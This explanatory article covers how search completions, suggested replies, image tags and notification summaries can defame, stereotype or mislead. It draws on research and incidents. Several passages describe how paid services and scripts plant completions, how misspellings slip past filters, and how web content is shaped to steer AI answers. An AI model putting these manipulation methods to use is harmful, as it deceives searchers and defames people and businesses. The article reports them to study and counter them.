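# Harm from small AI suggestions: search completions, suggested replies and automatic tags

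## What are small AI suggestions and how are they made?

A small suggestion is a short piece of AI output that appears during another task without anyone asking for it. Examples include the list of finished queries that appears when someone starts typing into a search box, the three possible replies under an email, the "beach" tag on a picture in a photo library, and a phone's one-line summary of forty unread group messages. Even suggestions this short can cause harm. Hiemstra (2020) recounts in *Reducing Misinformation in Query Autocompletions* that courts in France, Italy and Japan have all ruled against Google because its search box linked the name of a person or a training centre with fraud or crime.

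There are four main kinds of small AI suggestions. A search completion is a full query that a search box suggests while the user is typing; Google calls it a prediction, and most people know it as autocomplete. A suggested reply is a ready-made or drafted answer to a message, which the recipient can send as is or edit first. An automatic tag is a label that a model attaches to a photo, a post, a person or a place. A one-line summary shortens a notification or message thread so the user can read it at a glance.

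A suggestion counts as "unrequested" if the user didn't ask for that particular suggestion, even if they chose to turn the feature on. For example, notification summaries on Google's Pixel phones are off by default, according to 9to5Google's *Pixel AI Notification Summaries start rolling out*, but once the owner turns them on, they appear without further requests. Gmail's "Help Me Write" tool drafts an email when the user types an instruction, so its drafts are requested, and it has more in common with a chatbot.

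People also pay little attention to small suggestions and hardly judge them at all. Apple describes its notification summaries as something to scan for key details, and people probably read other small suggestions in much the same way. They can think critically about search completions when prompted. In *Users' Perspectives on Content Moderation of Web Search Autocomplete Suggestions*, Jhaver (2026) interviewed 20 regular search engine users and found that they saw completions as the output of an opaque system and could readily imagine inappropriate ones. However, the interviews focused their attention on completions, which an ordinary search doesn't do.

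### From a prefix to a list of completions

A search completion starts from a prefix, the characters that the user has typed so far. The system updates its list of suggestions each time the prefix changes, so it repeats the same short procedure several times before the user finishes a sentence.

A search completion system first gathers candidates by looking up earlier queries that match the prefix, the text the user has typed so far. *On the Social and Technical Challenges of Web Search Autosuggestion Moderation* (Hazen, Olteanu and colleagues at Microsoft, 2020) describes the usual aim as predicting the query that the user most likely intends, mainly from frequent queries in the search engine's logs. The system looks for the queries *q* with the highest P(*q* | *p*), the probability of *q* given the prefix *p*. The crudest estimate is the number of past searches for *q* divided by the number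 of past searches for anything that begins with *p*.

Google says it then adjusts the raw counts for the query's language, the location it comes from, trending interest and the user's own past searches. In an example on Google's blog, someone who types "driving test" in California sees different place names from someone in Ontario, who also sees the Canadian spelling "centre". A query of recent interest can rank above others that are more common over the long run. Just after a basketball team has a big win, for example, a prediction about that game may be more useful than one about the team in general. For a long and unusual prefix, the system may predict only the last few words of the query instead of the whole query. Google also draws on word patterns from across the web, so a completion may be a query that no one has ever typed in full.

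The last step is filtering. The system uses rules and classifiers to look for violent, sexual, hateful or otherwise unwanted candidates. It withholds the ones it finds, which is called suppression, and displays the rest.

A toy example shows how these steps interact. Suppose that a user types "quillby bakery", the name of an invented shop, and that the log holds five queries beginning with those words. To reward freshness, let the score be the count for the past 30 days plus five times the count for the past 24 hours. The user is also standing a few streets from the shop, so the system multiplies the score for "opening hours" by 1.5. (The weights are arbitrary; real systems use many more signals.)

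| Logged query | Past 30 days | Of which past 24 hours | Score with freshness | Score with place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| quillby bakery menu | 600 | 20 | 700 | 700 |
| quillby bakery opening hours | 450 | 15 | 525 | 788 |
| quillby bakery birthday cakes | 300 | 10 | 350 | 350 |
| quillby bakery rats | 150 | 120 | 750 | 750 |
| quillby bakery jobs | 90 | 3 | 105 | 105 |

If the search box has room for three completions, ranking them by raw search counts would give "menu", "opening hours" and "birthday cakes", in that order. Giving more weight to recent searches puts "rats" first and pushes "birthday cakes" off the list. Adjusting for the user's location then moves "opening hours" to the top, so the final list is "opening hours", "rats", "menu".

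A filter may not catch the second suggestion. A block list of slurs wouldn't include an ordinary word like "rats", and Google's policy against disparaging terms next to names protects named individuals, not bakeries. Google also tries to hold back predictions that are unlikely to lead to reliable content, such as unconfirmed rumours after a news event. A check of that kind might remove the suggestion about rats and move the one about birthday cakes up. If it doesn't, people checking when the shop closes will see "rats" beside its name. The counts don't show whether the shop has rats, since all 120 of those searches could come from readers of the same joke.

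### Replies, tags and summaries

Suggested replies work similarly, but start from a message instead of a prefix. *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) describes the system Google built for its Inbox email app, where it was already helping with 10% of replies from mobile devices. A small neural network first estimates the probability that the recipient will answer an email from a phone. If the estimate is below a threshold, the app offers nothing, and only about 11% of messages passed this step. The team thought it might be better to set the threshold slightly low because showing an unused suggestion does little harm, which is true as long as the worst outcome is a wasted line on the screen.

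For the messages that pass, a larger network scores possible replies by how probable each one is given the original message. It learned these probabilities from roughly 85 million emails that people had answered. The most probable reply is not always one that a company would want to show a user. The researchers' examples of sentences that people really send include "thanks hon!" and "Leave me alone". Google therefore let the network choose only from a fixed set of common sentences, which software had grouped by meaning and human raters had checked.

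The final step picks three replies that differ from one another. For the message "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?", nine of the network's ten top-scoring replies were some version of yes. The app offered "Sure, I'll be there.", "Yes, I can." and "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow." It included the refusal because of a hand-written rule. If the best candidates include an acceptance and no refusal, the system searches again among refusals only and puts the top-scoring one third. *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017) kept this sequence of trigger, scoring and diversification but changed the scoring method.

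An image-tagging model gives each label it knows a confidence score, and the software keeps the labels whose score reaches a threshold. *DetectLabels*, a documentation page for an image service that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells to app developers, gives the example of a coastal photo that scores 98.5 for "lighthouse", 79.2 for "rock" and 75.1 for "sea". The default threshold is 55, so all three become tags. A developer who raised it to 80 would keep only "lighthouse". The service also adds the broader categories each label belongs to, so a car is tagged "car", "vehicle" and "transportation", and one wrong label can add other wrong ones.

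Lowering the confidence threshold produces more tags, including more wrong ones, while raising it excludes more correct ones. The threshold does not account for how harmful each mistake would be. In the AWS service, a single minimum confidence level applies to every label in a request, so an insulting label for a person needs no more confidence than "rock" does. Developers can exclude particular labels by name, but only those they think of beforehand.

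One-line summaries are the newest of the four and have depended on language models from the start. On Pixel phones, a small version of Google's Gemini model writes them on the device. Apple also uses a model on the device, which the programmer Simon Willison understands to have about 3 billion parameters, very small by current standards. According to Google's *Use AI to manage your notifications*, the summary on a Pixel appears in the notification in place of the unread messages, and the owner has to expand or tap it to see the full thread.

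### Where language models have replaced older methods

Suggested replies have changed the most. Gmail adopted the three short answers in 2017, and Google's *Gemini in Gmail will now provide contextual Smart Replies* (2024) announced longer ones that a language model writes for each message. In January 2026 Google began rolling out another version, free to all Gmail users in the United States, which Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* describes as a one-click draft in the user's own tone. Fortune (2026) quoted Google as saying that the model learns the user's writing style, greetings, sign-offs and "what's going on in your life" from past emails. According to Google's help page, only paid plans include that personalisation, and the model may suggest "inaccurate or inappropriate information". Because the replies no longer come from a fixed set of checked sentences, there is no guarantee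 that a person has looked at a suggestion before anyone receives it.

Google still describes its web search completions as a reflection of real searches, but language models now write some completions inside apps and shops. *LocalSUG* (2026) reports a month-long trial of model-written suggestions on 10% of the traffic in a local-services app, where searches that found nothing fell by about 4%. *Unifying Ranking and Generation in Query Auto-Completion via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), by Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, gives the most informative comparison. The team, mostly at Apple, worked on a search engine for mobile apps. Their older system ranked queries from the log. The new one retrieves matching queries and apps and gives them to a language model, which writes the whole list.

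The older system could offer suggestions for 84.6% of searches, and the new one for 93.0%. In a live test on a tenth of the traffic, users of the new system typed 5.4% fewer characters and took suggestions 3.5% more often. But the share of searches with at least one unsafe suggestion also rose, from 0.37% to 0.65%. Dividing by coverage still gives rates of about 0.44% and 0.70%, so wider coverage alone doesn't explain the increase. A log of past queries contains plenty of unsafe material, but the language model was the riskier source in this case.

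Completions must also appear before the user finishes typing, and large models are slow. The model behind the shopping search in *AIGQ* (2026) takes several seconds per request, so the system computes personal suggestions ahead of time and stores them. The stored suggestions don't reflect anything the shopper has done since. Yuan and colleagues store lists for common prefixes, which a server can fetch in under a millisecond. They leave rare prefixes, for which there is the least data, to a smaller, weaker model that answers in about a tenth of a second. On the same test set, the smaller model gave at least one suggestion without support in the retrieved material for 16% of searches, compared with 9% for the larger model.

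### What an alignment failure means here

All of these systems learn to predict what people will type, send or click, or how they will label a picture. Their builders, however, want suggestions that are useful, accurate and decent. An alignment failure here is a suggestion that predicts behaviour well but lacks one of those qualities. Hazen and colleagues give the example of a user who believes that garlic cures cancer and types "garlic". The suggestion "garlic cures cancer" would be an excellent prediction of the user's query, even though the claim is false.

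The usual measure of success has the same gap. Researchers commonly take a real query from a log, feed its first few characters to the system and check how high up the list the full query appears. The score is one divided by the position, so first place scores 1 and second place scores 0.5. A system that lists a slander first therefore scores 1 if the user was about to type it. Hiemstra tried taking candidate suggestions from the clickable text of links on web pages instead of from query logs. In his test on 952 queries from 2006, link text scored 0.415 once the user had typed two words, against 0.354 for logs, although logs did better on shorter prefixes. This is decent evidence that a search engine can predict its users' queries well without drawing suggestions from past queries. The paper's title implies that link text also contains less misinformation, but Hiemstra left that question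 to future work.

Newer systems try to write the intended goal into training. Yuan and colleagues score each list for relevance, safety, expected engagement, variety and two kinds of grounding (does the query find real apps, and does it follow from the retrieved material?). The total reward is a weighted sum,

*R* = *w*₁*R*₁ + *w*₂*R*₂ + … + *w*₆*R*₆,

and the model learns to prefer lists with a higher *R*. Business needs help to set the weights. In a sum like this, enough extra engagement can in principle pay for a loss of safety, although the team also used its safety classifier to filter the training data.

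The researchers trained one version without the engagement term and one with it. Adding the term raised the larger model's engagement score, measured against the old system, from −1.3% to +6.6%. Quality ratings from people who compared lists side by side fell from +0.69 to +0.40, on a scale where +1 means a slight preference over the old system. Raters still preferred both versions to the old system, so the effect is modest. But it means that the acceptance rate, the share of displayed suggestions that people click, send or keep, can't be used to measure what they would choose on reflection.

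If an update made the search box show Ontario's test centres to drivers in California, that would be an ordinary bug. The code would no longer match its specification, and an engineer could find and correct the fault. The suggestion about the bakery's rats involves no such fault, because the counts are accurate and the formula did what its designers intended. Fixing it means changing the goal or adding a filter.

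Outsiders, such as a business or a group of trolls, can also deliberately push a query into the list of suggestions by submitting it many times. This is easiest for rare prefixes, where few genuine searches compete. Hazen and colleagues cite an estimate that about 0.5% of suggestions, across 14 million common prefixes, showed signs of commercial manipulation. Manipulation is hard to identify from query counts alone, because genuine searches can produce the same counts. For insults to public figures, Hazen and colleagues concede that it is often unclear whether a coordinated campaign or many separate hostile users produced the completion.

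## How does a search completion come to accuse or insult someone?

People can search for something without claiming it's true. Those who searched for rats at the invented bakery may only have wanted to read a joke. But when the search appears as a completion, it can look like an accusation, even if nobody who typed it believed it.

### Rumours, rare names and shared names

Hiemstra traces harmful completions to ordinary users who want to expose or confirm a rumour. For example, Bettina Wulff, a former first lady of Germany, sued Google because it suggested words like "escort" and "prostitute" when people searched for her name. Someone who doubted the rumour could have searched for the same words as someone who believed it, so search counts don't distinguish between them.

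News coverage adds to the effect. Hazen and colleagues compared a neutral, factual query with a derogatory one for each of two divisive American public figures, Maxine Waters and Tucker Carlson, over 18 months in 2018 and 2019. Searches jumped when the person was in the news, and the derogatory query often overtook the neutral one when the coverage was negative. A system that ranks completions by recent search counts can then replace the neutral completion with the insult until those searches are too old to count. The change can happen quickly. Search Engine Land's *How Google Instant's Autocomplete Suggestions Work*, from 2011, mentions completions that appeared within hours of a new search trend.

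An accusation can become a completion for a rarely searched name without any news event. Suppose that a search engine displays a completion once it makes up 1% of the searches for a name (an invented threshold). For an actor whose name gets a million searches a month, that takes 10,000 searches. For a plumber whose name gets 50, one search by a suspicious customer is enough. Golebiewski and boyd (2018), in *Data Voids*, describe how people can exploit topics on which there is little or no reliable material, and Hazen and colleagues apply the idea to rare prefixes. A search engine could protect the plumber by requiring a minimum number of searches before it displays any completion. *Dynamics in Search Engine Query Suggestions for European Politicians* (2026) points out that search engines keep the exact mechanisms obscure, so outsiders can't tell how well any such protection works.

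Two people can also share a name. The text of a query doesn't show whether the searcher meant a dentist or a convicted embezzler with the same name. Even if everyone who searches for the embezzler's trial has the right man in mind, new patients who look up the dentist's practice will still see "embezzlement" as a suggestion. Hiemstra mentions a Japanese man who couldn't find a job because searches for his name linked him with crimes he had nothing to do with. Either a namesake or a false rumour could explain that case.

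### Crude questions about groups

In 2013 UN Women ran an advertising campaign that used real search completions. The search box completed "women shouldn't" with "have rights" and "women cannot" with "be trusted". UN Women presented the completions as a sign of how widespread sexism is.

Search completions reflect what people who type a particular prefix search for, but they are weak evidence of what everyone else thinks. People who want to know about women's wages or health don't begin with "women shouldn't". Those who do are about to generalise, and many of the generalisations will be hostile. If only one user in ten thousand ever types that prefix, but most of them finish it with the same insult, the insult will top the list for everyone who types it.

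The same selection applies to nationalities, religions and age groups. *A comparison of online search engine autocompletion in Google and Baidu* (Liu, Pinoli and colleagues, 2024) found negative suggestions about all the social groups it covered.

### How a completion can keep itself in the list

A completion can stay on display because of searches that it prompted. Hiemstra calls this a destructive feedback loop. Users click an offensive completion, perhaps only because it baffles or shocks them, and the system learns its next suggestions from data that includes those clicks.

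The following numbers are invented. Let *u* be the share of people searching for a name who would add "fraud" without any prompting, and let *c* be the share of the rest who click the "fraud" completion when they see it. While the completion is on display, its share of all searches for the name is

*s* = *u* + *c*(1 − *u*).

If *u* is 2% and *c* is 10%, then *s* is 2% plus 10% of the remaining 98%, or 11.8%. Suppose that the search engine shows any completion that had a share of at least 1% in the previous month, and that the rumour dies out completely after the second month.

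| Month | Add "fraud" unprompted | Completion on display? | Click the completion | Total share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | No | 0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 2% | Yes | 9.8% | 11.8% |
| 3 | 0% | Yes | 10% | 10.0% |
| 4 | 0% | Yes | 10% | 10.0% |

Nobody thinks of fraud unprompted any more, but the share stays at 10%, ten times the threshold, for as long as people keep clicking the suggestion. One click per hundred searchers would be enough to keep it on the list. Discarding old searches doesn't remove it, because each month brings new clicks. The suggestion would not appear for someone who had never been the subject of a rumour, even though unprompted interest is the same for both people.

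This result holds only if the search engine counts a click on a completion as a full search, applies a fixed threshold so that completions don't compete for places, and doesn't filter the completion out. Google has a policy against disparaging terms beside a named individual, so if its filter works, the loop on Google is a greater danger to companies than to people.

The click rate also has to hold steady, which is the least realistic assumption. *On User Interactions with Query Auto-Completion*, a study of logs from Microsoft's search engine Bing, found that people engage much less with completions lower down the list. A completion that loses share may therefore drop a few places, attract fewer clicks and lose more share. Suppose each month's click rate is 0.8 times the previous month's share. After the rumour ends, the share falls from 11.8% to 9.4%, then 7.6%, and drops below 1% in the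 twelfth month. Under this assumption, the accusation disappears about a year after the rumour does.

A search engine could break the loop by counting only the queries that people type in full. In the example, the share would be zero in month 3 and the completion would disappear in month 4. Giving each click less than a tenth of the weight of a typed search would have the same effect, since a tenth of 10% is exactly the threshold. The engine could also estimate *u* directly by hiding the completion from a small random group of users and counting how many of them still search for it.

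Hiemstra cites a comparison by Stephens-Davidowitz, who found about 10% fewer searches asking whether Jews are evil in the year after Google removed that completion than in the year before. If nothing else changed, the completion had been producing roughly a tenth of those searches, far less than the 83% (9.8 of 11.8 percentage points) in the invented example. Publicity about the removal may have pushed searches up and hidden part of the drop, and Google continued to show many similar completions. Still, a tenth is far below the share we would expect if the completion stayed in the list only because people clicked on it.

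Hiemstra's proposal to use link text instead of query logs would prevent the loop, because clicking on a completion doesn't create a link. His test drew on about half a billion English web pages from 2009 and kept only phrases that occurred in links at least 15 times, which left 46 million. A single customer's suspicion about the plumber wouldn't get into that list.

It is still unclear whether link text would also produce fewer slanders. Links to news reports of an arrest could contain the same words as searches about it. Hiemstra points out that people can plant links too, and that links may be slower to reflect new events.

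### Completions that outsiders plant

The bakery's competitors could plant a damaging completion themselves, without waiting for a rumour to start. Wang, Mi and colleagues, in *Game of Missuggestions* (2018), tried to measure how often outsiders plant completions. The 0.5% estimate that Hazen and colleagues cite comes from this study. Every day from February to May 2017, Wang's team sent search phrases to the completion services of Google, Bing and Yahoo. They began with a million popular phrases and 900 gambling and drug terms, then submitted the completions they got back as new phrases, collecting 114 million different phrase-completion pairs.

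The researchers had no access to search logs, so they looked for completions that didn't fit the phrase. Their software first compared meanings by representing each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar contexts, and measuring how far the completion's words were from those of the phrase. For example, Google suggested "strongvault online backup free download" for "online backup free download". Strongvault was a program that installed adware, and its name rarely occurs near the other words. This step reduced the 114 million pairs to about 1 million suspicious ones.

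The second step was to run the suspicious completions as searches and compare the results with those for the original phrase. Norton, a well-known backup brand, appeared often in the top 20 results for "online backup free download", while Strongvault wasn't in the top 100. If so many people really wanted Strongvault, more web pages should have mentioned it, and web pages are much harder to fake in large numbers than searches.

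Wang and colleagues counted 383,000 manipulated completions, which made up 0.48% of the completions they collected from Google, 0.37% from Bing and 0.2% from Yahoo. About one in six of those on Google ranked in the top three. Manipulated completions stayed in the list for an average of 34 days, compared with 63 for legitimate ones.

The researchers inspected 1,000 of the pairs the software flagged and judged 95.4% of them correct. But they couldn't observe who had run the searches, so they relied on signs close to the ones the software used, such as whether an obscure product was missing from the results for the original phrase. A small firm that drew a burst of genuine interest could show the same signs. Their starting phrases also leaned towards commercial subjects such as legal and financial services, so the 0.48% figure doesn't measure how often an ordinary user sees planted completions.

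The researchers got more direct evidence by buying the service. A firm that charged $370 a month hired people around the United States to search Google for a phrase the researchers chose, click through to their website and then click another link there. The site recorded visits from 102 machines, averaging 5.4 visits a day. Within a month, after about 160 visits, the phrase was the first completion in the list. This suggests that for some prefixes, very few searches are enough to put a phrase first. This was only one trial, though, and a prefix with more competing searches would presumably need more.

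Other sellers automated the work. One distributed software that ran searches in its clients' browsers, so that the clients promoted one another's phrases. Another supplied a script, installed on about 10,000 websites, that sent searches to Chinese search engines from each visitor's browser.

These services promoted products and didn't attack people. Planting an accusation would take the same method, although a filter would be more likely to block it. Companies can also use the method to defend themselves. *Ten years on, search auto-complete still suggests slander and disinformation* (Kayser-Bril, 2020) reports that some pay workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to push an unwelcome suggestion down the list by searching for chosen terms.

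The measurements are more than nine years old, and search engines have had time to respond. FatRank, a marketing website, was still advertising "Google Suggest Manipulation Packages" in October 2025, though this doesn't show that the packages work. *Dynamics in Search Engine Query Suggestions for European Politicians* still relies on Wang and colleagues for the claim that deliberate searches can change suggestions.

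In *NOKEScam* (2025), Liu, Zhang and colleagues studied a related scam in which fraudsters use nonsense phrases so rare that only their own pages match. Anyone who searches for such a phrase finds the scam at the top of the results and may trust it because it ranks first. Working with a large Chinese search engine, the team found 153,975 of these phrases in seven months. The weakness is the same as with the plumber's name, but it affects search results rather than completions.

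Other manipulators now target AI answers, the text that search engines generate above their results. *GEOHunter* (2026) maps a network that uses "generative engine optimization", which means shaping web content so that AI answers will repeat it. *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google's spam policies now explicitly cover attempts to manipulate AI responses.

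### Which completions count as problematic

People object to more than accusations and insults in search completions. For *When Are Search Completion Suggestions Problematic?*, Olteanu, Diaz and Kazai (2020) ran experiments with crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. The researchers varied the prefix, what the user was supposedly looking for and the list of completions, and compared the workers' objections with an inventory of known problem types. All three also worked on Hazen and colleagues' paper, which sorts the content of problematic completions as follows.

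| Type of content | Prefix | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful speech | a person's name and "is" | a criminal |
| Illicit activities and speech | should I try | heroin |
| Manipulation, misinformation and controversy | climate change | is not proven |
| Stereotypes and bias | girls are | bad at math |
| Adult content | how to find | porn videos |
| Other, such as painful reminders | what is it like | to lose a child |

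Some of the paper's examples come from Bing's search logs, so Bing did not necessarily suggest them. The types also overlap. Hazen and colleagues list the accusation that someone "is a criminal" under harmful speech and the accusation that someone is "running a scam" under illicit speech, because defamation can be both hurtful and unlawful. Two people counting completions by type could therefore get different totals. For this reason, the paper also describes a completion by its target (such as a person, business, religion or disease), its wording and the harm it could do.

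Olteanu and colleagues distinguish completions that are problematic on their own from those that are problematic only for a particular prefix. "Why do teens commit suicide" is a reasonable search, but it is a bad suggestion for a parent who has typed "why do teens" and was going to ask why they sleep so late. The researchers found enough cases of this second kind to worry that the usual ways of labelling data overlook them. If the people who label examples for a filter see only the finished query, they will mark the suicide query as acceptable, and the filter will learn to let it through.

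Crowd workers also have trouble judging accusations. The word "fraud" next to the plumber's name is so harmful because it is false, and a stranger reading the list has no way of knowing that.

### Why software has trouble recognising them

Search queries average about four or five words, which often aren't enough to show what the user means. Hazen and colleagues give the example of "stupid girl jennifer nettles", which looks like an insult to the singer but refers to one of her songs. "Prince william trash" is probably a search for refuse collection in Prince William County, Virginia. Missing a harmful query is harder to prevent than flagging a harmless one. When Barack Obama's opponents spread the claim that he was a Muslim, queries repeating it contained no offensive words, so a filter that looks for such words couldn't catch them.

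Each detection method misses some harmful completions or withholds some innocent ones. A block list that contains "scum" will catch an insult to a person but also withhold "what is pond scum". Templates, such as a name followed by "is" and a term of abuse, are accurate for common phrasings but miss longer or more unusual ones. Machine-learning models catch more problematic queries than templates do, but also withhold more innocent ones.

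A completion's meaning also depends on who reads it. "Black and tan" is a beer cocktail in the United States, while in Ireland it recalls a brutal British military force. Labellers who know only the first meaning will approve it. Even labellers who understand the words may disagree. Hazen and colleagues expect a completion that calls a politician corrupt to seem more or less offensive depending on what the labeller thinks of that politician.

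Rare queries cause the most trouble because the system has few past examples to learn from and few competing searches to push a bad completion down. Some people also create rare queries on purpose to get past filters. In Bing's logs, Hazen and colleagues found misspelled insults such as "eediot", which readers understand at once but which aren't on a list of banned words. Because few other people search for a misspelling, it also takes fewer searches to make it appear as a completion.

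For accusations, they propose checking the facts. Before showing "serial killer" with a person's name, the system should confirm in a trusted database that the person is one. This would protect the plumber, who has no entry and so no confirmed crime. It could still fail the dentist, because the system might look up the name, find the embezzler's conviction and approve the completion.

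## What goes wrong with suggested replies and text completions?

A suggested reply goes out under the user's name. The recipient usually can't tell that the sender picked it from a list, so if the reply is rude, the sender seems rude. By contrast, only the person typing sees a search completion, and they can tell it came from the search engine. *I Can't Reply with That* (Robertson, Olteanu and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes direct harm, when a suggestion offends the user who sees it, from indirect harm, when the user sends it and it upsets the recipient or damages their relationship. A suggested reply can also misdescribe a third person, who may never see it.

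Indirect harm happens only if the user sends the suggestion, so the user has a chance to prevent it. In Google's first version of Smart Reply, one tap put the suggestion into a draft and a second tap sent it. Even so, some people Robertson and colleagues interviewed had wrongly assumed that clicking a suggestion would send it immediately.

### The prototype that offered "I love you"

Google Research's *Computer, respond to this email* (2015) reports that an early prototype of Smart Reply suggested "I love you" in reply to almost anything. Google staff were testing it on their work email at the time, according to the company's product announcement, *Computer, respond to this email: Introducing Smart Reply in Inbox by Gmail*.

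The prototype was doing what its builders had trained it to do, which was to produce probable replies. People write "I love you" very often in email, as they do "Thanks" and "Sounds good". When a message gave the network little to go on, these common replies were the safest guesses. The engineers' solution was to adjust each reply's probability for how common the reply is in general. In its simplest form, the score for a reply *r* to a message *o* becomes

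score = P(*r* | *o*) / P(*r*).

Suppose that a colleague writes "Could you send me the slides?" and that the network gives these invented probabilities:

| Possible reply | Probability given this message | Probability across all messages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| I love you | 4% | 5% | 0.8 |
| Will do. | 3% | 1% | 3 |
| Slides attached. | 2% | 0.02% | 100 |

"I love you" ranks first by probability alone but last by the ratio, because the request for slides makes it slightly less likely than usual. Dividing by the full probability can overcorrect, though, by giving a very rare sentence a huge score if it fits the message even slightly. Kannan and colleagues describe a version that applies only a light penalty to replies that would suit many different messages.

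Google doesn't seem to have banned the phrase "i love you". Kannan and colleagues mention it as one of the groups of sentences from which they began building their fixed set of replies. The human raters who checked that set judged whether each sentence belonged in its group, for example as a way of saying thanks. This check didn't cover whether the sentence would suit a supervisor or a grieving friend.

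The network also favoured positive replies. Kannan and colleagues think this reflects how people write email, where agreement may be more common and refusals less direct. Their rule for adding a refusal dealt with part of the problem, and users seem to have wanted the choice. The third suggestion, usually the one added for variety, made up 20% of the suggestions people used, and clicks fell by about 7.5% when the team switched off the whole variety step. Here, the change that raised the acceptance rate also served users' interests, but that may not always be so. Robertson and colleagues, for example, worry about a person who is asked to work over the weekend and offered "Yes, absolutely" as a ready-made reply.

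### Pronouns in Smart Compose

Gmail's Smart Compose, which Google introduced in May 2018, suggests the rest of a sentence as the user writes it. By late that year it helped with 11% of messages sent from Gmail's website, according to Global News' *Google blocks gendered pronouns like 'her' or 'him'*. Before the launch, a Google researcher typed that he was meeting an investor next week, and the system suggested "Do you want to meet him?" *Gmail Smart Compose* (2019) reports that the system suggested "her" when the writer was meeting a nurse.

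A text completion system can exaggerate the imbalance in its data. Suppose "him" is the pronoun that follows in 70% of the emails that mention an investor. A system that always shows the most probable pronoun will then suggest "him" every time. A writer who knows the investor is a woman can correct the mistake, but one who doesn't may send it, and the investor may learn that someone assumed she was a man.

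The team of about 15 engineers and designers tried several other solutions, but none removed the bias well enough to be worthwhile, so they withheld every suggestion that contained a gendered pronoun. The ban affected fewer than 1% of the cases in which Smart Compose would have made a suggestion, and Google extended it to Smart Reply. Because it affected so few suggestions, the ban was sensible, even though it also removed pronouns that would have been correct.

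Banning pronouns doesn't remove the assumption about gender behind them, which can show up in other words. Phone keyboards from Google and Apple were still completing "police" as "policeman" and "sales" as "salesman" when Global News published its report. Google also blocked slurs, expletives and mentions of tragic events in its predictive tools. Like the pronoun ban, these rules cover only the kinds of words that someone had thought to block.

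Smart Compose also carried a privacy risk, because a model trained on billions of private sentences could repeat one person's secret in another person's draft. Google tested for this and, according to *Gmail Smart Compose*, made sure the model memorised only common phrases that several users had written.

Programmers get similar suggestions from inline code completion, which proposes the next lines of a program as they type. Suppose a programmer is writing a page that looks up customers by name. The quick way is to insert whatever the visitor types directly into a database command. This works for ordinary names, but an attacker can type a fragment of a command and make the database return every customer's record. The safe way keeps the visitor's text separate from the command. If the insecure version is common in the code the model learned from, it will be a good prediction and may appear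 first. The programmer tries it with a few names, sees that it works and keeps it. An attack would then harm the customers, who had no chance to reject the suggestion.

### Replies that don't fit the situation

A suggested reply such as "Yup" can be fine for a friend but risky to send to a new boss. Robertson and colleagues first interviewed 15 people at a large technology company to find out which suggestions cause problems and when. One participant thought about half of suggested replies seemed impolite because they were so short. Another once typed out a suggestion instead of clicking it, to keep "a little bit of autonomy". Several worried about cheerful replies to bad news, such as "that's great news" after a death.

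The researchers then wrote 132 pairs of an email and a reply, covering seven kinds of problem.

| Kind of problem | Content of the email | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Dissonant | The sender's medical check went well | That's too bad. |
| Confusing | The sender encloses some documents | You are very special. |
| Impolite | The sender will be nearby and suggests meeting | No. |
| Unprofessional | The sender has lost an email and wants another copy | Yup. |
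| Too positive | The sender promises attachments for later | You are fantastic! |
| Gender-assuming | The sender feels ill and will see a doctor | Let me know what he says. |
| Culture-specific | The sender proposes coffee | I am down for that. |

Each pair appeared in 12 versions, which varied the email's sender (coworker, supervisor, mentor, friend, sibling or parent) and whether it had a greeting and sign-off. Six crowd workers judged each version, and in total 259 workers in North America gave 9,504 ratings. They rated how appropriate, professional, polite, positive and sufficient the reply was and said whether they would send it unchanged. They could also rewrite it.

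Judges considered dissonant replies the least appropriate, worse even than impolite ones. The sender's identity made a modest difference. Judges would have sent 39.6% of the replies unchanged to a parent and 35.6% to a supervisor. Whether the email had a greeting and sign-off changed the figure by only 0.6%. When judges rewrote replies, 79% of the rewrites added words and 11% removed some. Many of the additions were simply "thanks" or "sorry".

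The rewrites also revealed a problem that wasn't apparent from the ratings. Replies that assumed someone's gender scored fairly well on every scale, yet judges expressed concern about the assumption in more than 80 explanations. Some judges changed "she" to "they" because the email didn't mention the person's gender. A company that only asked people to rate its suggestions could conclude that pronouns weren't a problem. Click counts would be even less informative, since someone may click a suggestion and then correct it.

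The experiment is better evidence of which mistakes people mind than of how common those mistakes are. Judges rewrote replies in 70% of the tasks, but the researchers had chosen pairs of emails and replies that were likely to be bad. Just over half of the replies were unchanged suggestions from a large email provider, but the researchers matched them with emails of their own, and the provider's system might never have offered "That's too bad" in reply to good news. The judges were also looking for faults, while people clearing an inbox mostly aren't.

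Personalisation seems an obvious way to make replies fit better, but it can fail for the same reason. Smart Compose mixed a model of everyone's email with a small model of the user's own:

*P* = α*P*(personal) + (1 − α)*P*(global).

In Google's tests, results were best when α, the weight given to the personal model, was 0.4. If a user often writes "love you" to her family, the personal model might give that phrase a probability of 30% after certain words, while the global model gives it 1%. The mixture then gives 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 1%, or 12.6%. The personal model learned from all the mail she had sent over several months and used only the last few words typed to make its predictions, so it had little way of telling whether she was writing to her sister or her supervisor. Clicks on suggestions still rose by about 6% after Google launched the personal model.

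Robertson and colleagues warn that a system trained on one person's messages could miss how that person changes their language for different recipients. Gmail's current suggested replies imitate the tone of the user's past emails. A modern language model can use more of the conversation to work out who the recipient is, but it can still guess wrong, and users may find the mistake harder to recognise when the reply is in their own style.

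### Drafted replies to patients

Doctors and nurses now get suggested replies too. When a patient writes through a hospital's online portal, software can draft an answer for a clinician to edit or discard. Epic, a large supplier of medical records software, uses OpenAI's models for this. The drafts are much longer than "Sounds good", but they also appear without the clinician asking for each one. A mistake in a draft can lead to a patient's death.

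Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) tested such drafts with six radiation oncologists in Boston in *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages*. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote 100 fictional cases, each with a question from a cancer patient. After an oncologist corrected the cases, GPT-4 drafted a reply to each question. The doctors first answered messages themselves and later edited GPT-4's drafts until they were fit to send. In 156 assessments of the drafts, the doctors saw a risk of severe harm in 11 (7.1%) and a risk of death in one (0.6%). Most of the harmful drafts misjudged how urgent the problem was or failed to make the urgency clear. These figures are for drafts before editing, so they aren't the rate at which patients would receive dangerous advice.

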